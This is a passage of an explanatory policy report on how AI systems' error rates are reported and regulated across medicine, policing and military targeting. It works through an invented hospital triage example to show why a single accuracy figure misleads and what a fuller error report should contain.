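- An agency can decide that a system's output isn't really a principal basis for its decisions.

The last of these could be important for facial recognition, because an agency that treats a match as a lead rather than evidence, as British police do, could argue that the match isn't a principal basis for an arrest. That argument would be weak if investigators relied on matches in practice, and the memorandum allows a high-impact finding even where a person reviews the output. Agencies must publish a summary of each such decision and each waiver, but they don't have to publish the impact assessments or test results.

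Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it covers a veterans' hospital but not a private hospital or a city police department. It doesn't apply to national security systems, which include most targeting software.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance that agencies can use when testing AI systems. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends reporting accuracy together with a realistic test set that represents expected conditions of use. It also suggests considering false-positive and false-negative rates, how well people and AI perform together, and results for different segments of the data. A single headline figure would fall well short of this advice. A NIST report from February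 2026 also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to ChatGPT Health, whose results on four emergency vignettes do not establish how it performs in emergencies generally.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the manufacturer's evidence before most AI-enabled medical devices go on sale. Manufacturers usually take the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The standard a new device must meet therefore depends partly on an older product.

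The agency's most detailed advice on error rates is in a draft from January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes it as a 67-page document that covers a product's whole life cycle. The draft recommends testing on data that the developer didn't use for training and that represents the intended patients. It also recommends that manufacturers report results with confidence intervals and for subgroups such as age, sex and race, and that they plan how to monitor the device after release. It includes a template for a model card, a short summary of how a model works and performs.

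A manufacturer that reported only one overall performance figure would not meet the FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, but the draft isn't binding. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the document as a draft in May 2026. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, for guidance the agency intends to publish as resources permit. The final version would also be a recommendation, though a manufacturer that didn't follow it would need to convince reviewers that its own approach was adequate.

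FDA reviewers see more evidence about an AI device than hospitals do. Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the agency had cleared or approved between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 59 devices didn't give the evaluation's sample size, so a buyer couldn't have calculated a confidence interval from them. Only 17 of the 130 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. These devices predate the draft guidance, and the manufacturers may have given the agency results that the summaries left out.

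The FDA also has to account for models that change. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that sets out the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (King & Spalding, 2024) dates the final guidance on these plans to 4 December 2024, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes an August 2025 version that explains when a change still needs a new application.

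These plans are a sensible response to distribution shift because they let a manufacturer retrain, without waiting for another review, a model that has started to miss patients. However, the error rates in the original approval may then describe a version that no hospital still uses, so a buyer should also ask for the results of the latest update.

US law exempts from FDA regulation certain programs that advise clinicians, provided the clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The manufacturer of an exempt program doesn't need to show anyone its error rates before selling it.

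### Reporting guidelines for medical studies

Hospitals can also learn about a model from published studies, which are subject to the most demanding standards for error information. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. It requires researchers to explain why they chose their performance measures, which may include calibration and clinical usefulness, and to report the results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. Researchers testing an existing model should compare their patients with those in the development data, which helps readers spot a distribution shift.

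STARD-AI (2025) is a 40-item checklist for studies of AI's diagnostic accuracy. Like the older STARD checklist, it requires a table comparing the system's results with the reference labels. For a yes-or-no test, the table counts true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so a hospital can work out the PPV (the share of positive results that are correct) at its own base rate. Researchers must also say how they chose the threshold and whether they set it in advance.

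A single overall figure would not satisfy either checklist, TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI, but no regulator makes approval depend on them, and journals differ in how strictly they require authors to follow them. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 studies of machine-learning prediction models against the original 2015 TRIPOD checklist. A typical study reported 39% of the items that applied to it, and about 6% of studies fully reported the model's performance. Those studies appeared before TRIPOD+AI, so they don't show whether the new version works better. STARD-AI is even more recent, and few researchers will have had time to plan and publish a study under it.

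### Police forecasting and facial recognition

The AI Act bans some police uses of AI outright. Cooley notes that the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and that the Omnibus left them in place. Police may not use AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality, however accurate the predictions are.

The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. The ban doesn't cover a system that helps an officer assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link that person to it. A tool that predicts reoffending partly from a person's criminal record would probably count as high-risk instead, and from December 2027 its provider would have to declare its accuracy.

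Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban too. They don't clearly match any of the police uses on the Act's high-risk list, which mostly concern judgements about individuals. A company could therefore sell software like Geolitica's in the EU without having to declare how accurate it is.

The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance as necessary and proportionate. A judge could hardly assess that without knowing how often the system makes mistakes, but the Act doesn't set a maximum error rate. From December 2027, two people will have to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, although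 EU or national law can exempt the police.

Britain has no statute specifically for police facial recognition, so police rely on their general powers and have to follow human rights, data protection and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by never trying to find out whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A British force therefore can't lawfully rely on one overall error rate.

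The ruling didn't set a maximum acceptable difference between groups, and it doesn't require police to publish the results of their checks. Despite the duty to check for bias, the data protection regulator heard about the bias in the custody-photo software only after a year's delay.

The Home Office began consulting on a new legal framework and a single oversight body in December 2025, and in 2026 it announced plans for stronger laws. A new law could require police forces to test software in the conditions where they will use it, and to publish the threshold they use and the error rates for each group at that threshold. Until Parliament passes such a law, each force largely decides for itself what evidence is enough.

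### Targeting software

The main US policy on AI in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic tests to show that a weapon works as intended against an adversary who adapts, and new tests if the system changes significantly. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't specify an error measure or a maximum error rate, or require the military to publish test results.

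It is unclear whether US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers software that nominates targets. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, so a system that only suggests targets for a person to approve doesn't qualify. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which may identify and prioritise targets as long as an operator chooses which ones to attack. These need testing but not approval by senior officials. But a separate program such as Maven, which passes possible targets to many different weapons, may not count as part of any particular weapon.

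*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still apply the definition mainly to drones and munitions, although software now does much of the target selection. The paper calls for the directive to cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but its proposed definition is narrower because it still requires the software to be capable of selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention. A system that produces a kill list for officers to approve could remain outside that definition.

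On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum also revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The January 2023 text still appears to be the only public version, so outsiders can't tell whether the revision will mention target-nominating software or error rates.

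People disagree about what the revision should do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions, on the grounds that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. A letter published by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego warns against shortening tests, since the president's memorandum directed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on one set of proposals in Congress. Legislative text titled *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would have the secretary of defense give notice of any waiver of the directive, which would show that the military had skipped a step but not how often the weapon was wrong.

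Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer who took that wording seriously would need to know how a weapon's error rate varies with terrain, weather and the presence of civilians, which a single average can't show. But the article doesn't specify what evidence a review must contain, and states don't have to publish their reviews.

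Lawyers also disagree about whether a program that recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare", because it doesn't injure anyone directly but can determine whom an army attacks. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, so Article 36 doesn't bind the countries behind Maven and Lavender. The United States does review the legality of new weapons under its own policy.

A review is also less useful if the software changes soon afterwards. In *Winning by the Rules*, an article about improving weapons reviews, Wood and Hamilton (2026) take it as well known that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models, reviewers may have to approve a system before anyone has tested it where soldiers will use it.

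Negotiators at the United Nations in Geneva could have agreed on a broader standard in September 2026. Citing anonymous sources, Yu (2026) reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that American and Russian diplomats used the final 15 hours of talks to delete wording that would have required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. That wording would have given critics a basis for asking to see an error rate, though it would not have set one.

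Because none of these rules requires armies to publish error rates, the public has to rely on journalists and anonymous officers for figures about systems such as Maven and Lavender.

### Where the rules fall short

The table compares the main requirements with the ways an error rate can mislead. The medical column combines the FDA's draft guidance with the two reporting checklists, none of which is binding.

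| | EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 | US federal agencies | Medicine | UK police facial recognition | US weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate in use | Not specified | Not specified | Published counts let a buyer recalculate the PPV | Not specified | Not specified |
| Uncertainty | Not specified | Not specified | Confidence intervals | Not specified | Not specified |
| Groups | Accuracy for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Effects on civil rights, but no error rates | Results for key subgroups | Checks for racial and sex bias | Steps to limit bias, but no error rates |
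| Correlated errors | Two separate checks of a face match, with possible exemptions | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Distribution shift | Known limits on accuracy; monitoring | Monitoring for changes in the system or its context | Monitoring; comparison with the developer's patients | Not specified | Realistic tests; new tests after major changes |
| Feedback loops | Only for systems that keep learning | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

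Officials may still need to address a problem marked "not specified." For instance, an agency whose tests must reflect real-world outcomes ought to consider the base rate. But a vendor that omits the base rate has not clearly broken a rule, and an official who has never heard of base rates won't know to ask for it.

Correlated errors receive the least attention. Most of these regimes rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes, and the AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems can remain aware of automation bias. None of the binding rules requires anyone to measure how many wrong outputs overseers accept, or how many people would be wronged by several institutions at once because those institutions use the same model.

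The AI Act is the only one of these rules that explicitly mentions feedback loops. Developers must limit the risk that biased outputs will influence a system's future inputs, but only if the system continues to learn after release. This requirement would help with a high-risk system that retrains on records its own outputs have shaped, but it wouldn't cover the radiotherapy model in van Amsterdam and colleagues' example, which never changed after release.

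## What an error report for a deployment decision should contain

A hospital, police force or army can refuse to consider a system until the vendor fills in a short standard form, even if no law requires one. Each of these eight items guards against a mistake that's easy to make from a headline error rate alone.

| Item | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Counts of all four outcomes at the threshold the buyer will use, with the software version and the source of the reference labels | Approving a system that looks accurate because it rarely raises an alarm |
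| Expected misses and false alarms per year at the local base rate | Borrowing a PPV from a place where the target is more common |
| Confidence intervals, based on the number of independent cases | Mistaking luck in a small test for good performance |
| Results by group, condition and severity | Overlooking people or situations that an average hides |
| Failures the system shares with the people or software that check it | Multiplying two miss rates as if the errors were independent |
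| Results of current practice on the same cases | Comparing the system with perfection, or with nothing |
| A plan for learning the truth after launch | Judging the system by records it has shaped |
| Limits of use and conditions for stopping | Letting an approval outlast the conditions of the test |

### An invented triage tool

In an invented example, an emergency department has 50,000 visits a year, of which 1,000 are emergencies. A vendor proposes replacing the nurses' judgement about who can wait with a triage tool that has a 4% error rate. The hospital runs the tool on 10,000 of its own past visits. Doctors who haven't seen the tool's output then decide from the full records which visits were emergencies.

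| | Test of 10,000 visits | Expected per year | 95% interval per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 140 | 700 | 630 to 760 |
| Misses | 60 | 300 | 240 to 370 |
| False alarms | 340 | 1,700 | 1,530 to 1,890 |
| True all-clears | 9,460 | 47,300 | 47,110 to 47,470 |

The vendor's 4% error rate is correct, since 400 of the 10,000 answers were wrong. But the tool misses three in ten emergencies, and about seven in ten of its alarms are false (a PPV of 29%). The interval for the miss rate is wide because the test included only 200 emergencies. It would be wider if many of those visits came from the same few patients.

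The yearly figures apply only to this hospital. At another hospital with the same number of visits but half as many emergencies, the tool's PPV would be 17%.

The next part of the form divides the results by age and compares them with the nurses' original decisions on the same visits. Nurses currently miss 200 emergencies a year and send 2,500 patients for urgent assessments they don't need.

| Per year | Under 65 | 65 and over |
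|---|---|---|
| Visits | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Emergencies | 600 | 400 |
| Emergencies the tool misses | 120 | 180 |
| Emergencies nurses miss | 110 | 90 |
| Emergencies both miss | 60 | 70 |
| Emergencies only the tool finds | 50 | 20 |
| The tool's false alarms | 700 | 1,000 |
| False alarms for patients the nurses would not have sent | 500 | 700 |
| The tool's PPV | 41% | 18% |

The tool misses 20% of emergencies among younger patients and 45% among older ones. Nurses miss 200 emergencies a year, and the tool also misses 130 of them, probably because some patients don't look ill to anyone on arrival. As a second check, the tool would therefore find 70 of the 200, about half as many as if its errors were independent of the nurses'.

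The form should also grade the misses by severity. Suppose the doctors judge that six of the 60 misses in the test could have led to death or lasting harm. That would mean about 30 such misses a year, although with only six cases the true figure could be from 11 to 65. If most of the six patients had severe chest pain, the hospital could keep sending every patient with that symptom for immediate assessment, whatever the tool's output.

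### How the decision changes

The last column of this table gives the net benefit of each of the hospital's options as a number of emergencies found per year, treating a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Option | Misses | False alarms | Error rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 200 | 2,500 | 5.4% | 750 |
| Tool replaces the nurses' judgement | 300 | 1,700 | 4.0% | 666 |
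| Nurses, plus the tool's alarms for under-65s | 150 | 3,000 | 6.3% | 790 |
| Nurses, plus the tool's alarms for everyone | 130 | 3,700 | 7.7% | 796 |

Ranking these options by error rate puts them in exactly the wrong order. Replacing the nurses' judgement gives the lowest error rate, but it would add 100 missed emergencies a year to avoid 800 unnecessary assessments. That trade-off makes sense only if a missed emergency is less than eight times as bad as an unnecessary assessment, so the hospital should refuse the vendor's proposal.

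A narrower use looks better. If nurses keep making their own decisions and the tool only adds alarms for patients under 65, it leads to ten unnecessary assessments for each extra emergency it finds. The test found only ten such emergencies, but even the pessimistic end of the interval is about 21 unnecessary assessments per emergency. Doctors who think a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm can approve this use, after a few weeks of running the tool without showing its alarms to check that it receives live data correctly.

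For older patients, the alarms lead to 35 assessments for each extra emergency found, but this estimate comes from only four patients in the test. The true number could be anywhere from 14 to about 130, so the hospital should run a longer silent trial before showing staff these alarms. Even if a full year's trial found the expected 20 extra emergencies, the range would still be 23 to 57, so the hospital might need to pool its results with those of similar hospitals.

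Neither past records nor a silent trial can show how nurses will react to the tool. Nurses may watch patients less closely when no alarm appears. Among older patients, the tool gives no alarm for 110 emergencies a year that nurses would catch on their own. If nurses began to miss more than 18% of those, the added misses would cancel out the 20 extra emergencies the tool finds. Among younger patients, nurses would have to miss more than 83%, which is another reason to start with them.

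### Conditions attached to the approval

Once nurses see the alarms, prompt treatment can make a correct alarm look false, so doctors should decide from the full record whether each case was an emergency. To find missed emergencies, the hospital can look for patients who return within three days or appear in the death register, and check a random sample of patients who triggered no alarm.

The approval should name the person who checks for failures, because they often go unnoticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert went off, and people learned of the problem from an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The 36 aren't a random sample, and they can't include failures that nobody noticed.

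The hospital should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the alarms. For example, it might switch them off if sensitivity among under-65s falls from 80% to 70%. Detecting that fall takes about 137 emergencies, or roughly 12 weeks at this hospital, provided staff find the emergencies the alarms miss. Other triggers could be a cut in nurses, a change of threshold or an untested update. Ish and colleagues recommend checking regularly whether people still use a system as planned and devote the same resources to acting on its output.

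A quick way to test an update is to run the old and new versions on the same saved cases and count how many outcomes change. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose this as a standard measure. If an update changed 1% of outcomes, about 500 of this hospital's patients a year would get a different answer, even if the error rate stayed at 4%. The count doesn't show whether the new answers are better, so doctors would still need to review the cases that changed.

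### Proposals from 2026

Researchers proposed several more detailed kinds of error report in 2026. They have tried two of these kinds on real data, but none of the papers tests whether officials make better decisions with the extra information.

One approach is to plot a system's error rate on the cases it handles without a human against the share of cases it handles that way. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, used such curves to work out how much human review an AI agent needs. They gave 16 agents 750 questions about past patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts above a confidence threshold stand, and a clinician reviews the rest, so

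overall accuracy = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong. A hospital that compared only accuracy would miss this difference in workload.

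The test also shows why a report should include confidence intervals. With people reviewing 10.9% of its verdicts, another model, GLM-5.2, reached an estimated 76.2% on the second half of the cases, but it still failed because the lower limit of its confidence interval was 72.5%.

However, no clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time. If reviewers were right only 80% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target but GPT-5.4 would narrowly miss it. Real reviewers could do worse than that, since they would see the cases the agents found hardest and might adopt the agents' mistakes.

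The 76% target is also low for clinical work. The published figures imply that about 16% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts were wrong, and about 22% of GPT-5.4's. At a target of 85%, people would have to review more than 90% of every agent's cases. That result partly reflects the method, because the researchers aimed five percentage points above each target. For the 85% target, they therefore aimed for 90%, the most their assumption about reviewers allows. The method has an optional limit on severe harm, but this test counted every wrong verdict equally. For triage, a hospital would need separate curves for misses and false alarms.

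*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with tests of five properties. They check whether small changes in how the data are recorded alter a model's decisions, whether it works equally well for different groups, how many decisions change when the threshold moves, whether its scores match patients' needs, and whether it is fast and its explanations are consistent. For the main tests, a model passes if the whole confidence interval is on the right side of a limit and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", which gives an official a clear reason to ask for more data, as with the older patients in the invented hospital.

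Bellibatlu and colleagues trained their own models and ran the tests on one synthetic and six public health data sets, plus three on credit and income. On records from 99,492 American hospital stays, small changes in the data altered only 0.04% of decisions, easily passing that test. But AUROC differed by 0.262 between the best-served and worst-served groups, far above the limit of 0.05.

Some of the tests need work before anyone uses them to approve a system. A model that never raises an alarm would pass the first test perfectly, because its decisions never change. The threshold test is too strict. It allows at most 10% of decisions to change when the threshold moves anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and no model passed it on any of the ten data sets. Few hospitals would move a threshold that far, and on the synthetic data, a shift of five percentage points changed only about 2% of decisions.

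The group comparison can also mislead. On the synthetic data, the gap of 0.059 came from comparing people aged 75 and over with people whose race was recorded as "other", although these groups can overlap. The gap between racial groups alone was 0.031, within the limit. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe their limits as starting values and say the tests still need prospective validation with clinical teams.

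Bajaj sensibly suggests setting a failure budget before choosing a model. Experimental tools may have up to 100 failures per 1,000 requests, internal office tools 20, customer services 5, and critical uses such as medical triage only 1. A critical failure counts as three failures, a high-severity one as two, a medium one as one and a low-severity one as half.

The budgets work badly for the invented hospital. Suppose the 30 most dangerous misses are critical, the other 270 are high-severity and the false alarms are low-severity. The tool would then have 1,480 weighted failures a year, about 30 times its budget of 50. But the nurses' false alarms alone come to 1,250, so applying the budget literally would mean closing the triage desk. The weights also favour replacing the nurses, because even a critical miss counts only six times as much as a false alarm.

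Bajaj demonstrates the budgets only on an invented company and uses the documented failures to test a scheme for classifying failures. In the demonstration, one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 credit decisions should use up 5% of the budget, but the printed table mistakenly lists 50% and marks the system with a warning. Readers can spot the mistake only because the paper also gives the number of failures and the number of requests.

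Abbas and colleagues offer the broadest list, but it is conceptual and untested. Their minimum report for systems built on language models covers useful work done, the ability to recognise uncertain cases, failures by severity, running costs, human workload, changes after updates, stored personal data and the quality of evidence. They would put a price on minor failures but set a maximum probability for severe ones, so that convenience could not offset severe harm. These limits would have to hold for each affected group, and the operator shouldn't set them alone.

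Showing that a tool meets a strict limit on severe harm requires a large test. To support a limit of one severe miss per 10,000 visits, the hospital would need about 30,000 visits with no severe misses. The triage tool had six severe misses in 10,000 visits.

None of the four proposals requires a comparison with current practice, which is what changed the decision most in the invented hospital.

### The case for a single number

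There are reasonable arguments for giving officials just one number. They must approve or reject the system, so someone has to weigh the results. If the report doesn't combine them, an official may do it by instinct.

Net benefit or expected cost can summarize the results in a single number if the calculation uses the local base rate, the comparison includes current practice, and no option exceeds a limit on severe harm or harm to a particular group. People must also roughly agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the hypothetical hospital, adding alarms for patients under 65 is better than relying on the nurses alone for anyone who considers a miss more than ten times as bad as a false alarm.

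A summary score can mislead even when it includes the right quantities, if it combines them badly. Abbas and colleagues compare a system that costs $0.01 per request and completes 20% of requests with one that costs $0.10 per request and completes 90%, where each completed request is worth $1. Dividing value by cost gives scores of 20 and 9, which ranks the first system higher even though it completes few requests. Subtracting cost from value gives $0.19 and $0.80 per request, which ranks the more useful second system higher.

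Even a sound summary figure should appear with the counts behind it. Suppose a rival triage tool finds 680 emergencies and raises 700 false alarms. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, its net benefit is 666, the same as the first tool's. The first tool is better for someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad, and the rival for someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad. With the counts, both people can check whether the recommendation suits them, a hospital can redo the calculation when its base rate changes, and anyone can catch an arithmetic mistake like the one in Bajaj's table.

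The first page should list the options and their yearly counts, with the details on later pages, because busy officials won't read a long report. A single error rate is quicker to read, but it could lead them to replace nurses with a tool that misses more emergencies. Ish and colleagues also recommend teaching the standard measures to the officials who buy AI systems.

Reporting more measures also makes it easier to quote them selectively. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool is 96% accurate and that 99.4% of the patients it clears are not emergencies. A critic could reply, also truthfully, that it misses 30% of emergencies and that 71% of its alarms are false. All four figures come from the same four counts, so publishing the counts lets readers work out any of these measures that a speaker leaves out. The hospital can also reduce the temptation to quote selectively by choosing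 its summary measure before the test.

The most serious objection is that current practice may be worse than the AI. A hospital that demands eight items from a vendor but never measures its nurses' performance will tend to keep its current practice. Each week without the alarms for younger patients means about one more missed emergency, so a 12-week silent trial would mean about 12 more. A hospital should therefore ask only for tests that could change its decision, and measure its staff's performance on the same cases.

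This objection is a reason to compare the tool with people, but not to use error rates for the comparison. The invented nurses have a higher error rate than the tool but miss fewer emergencies. Ish and colleagues also consider matching human performance too narrow a standard, because it sets a minimum without showing how much value a system adds or how best to use it. Here the tool misses more emergencies than the nurses but is still useful as a second check.

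### What a reviewer could see in secret systems

An army can't publish everything on this form. If it revealed that its software rarely recognises tanks in snow, an enemy would know to put its tanks in snowy areas. Publishing the threshold or the data sources could also help people avoid detection.

But an army can keep those details secret and still disclose how it tests its systems. The study by Ish and colleagues, which went through a Defense Department security review before publication, explains how to evaluate intelligence software using artificial examples. An army could publish its form, its definition of a correct target and its rules for stopping in the same way.

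A reviewer with a security clearance could see the completed form. The reviewer should work outside the unit that uses the system and should be able to suspend it. For a system like the one described in the Lavender reports, the reviewer would need:

- the exact size and date of each accuracy check, and the threshold and definition of a militant in force at the time;
- a random sample of people the system marked and another of people it didn't mark;
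- evidence about those people from a source the system didn't use;
- every later change to the threshold, the definition or the software;
- the time officers spent on each target, and how often they rejected one;
- a record linking each output to any strike that followed, and to what the army later learned about who died.

The army could publish much of this without helping an enemy. It could report whether it checked people the system hadn't marked, how many cases it reviewed, the interval for the share of people wrongly marked, and whether any condition for stopping had been met. If exact figures would reveal how many people it was tracking, it could delay them or give ranges. Even the sample size and the definition of a militant would let outsiders judge how far to trust the reported 90%.

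A reviewer with security clearance should also be able to receive evidence from families, hospitals and groups such as Airwars, because they may know things about the dead that aren't in any classified file.
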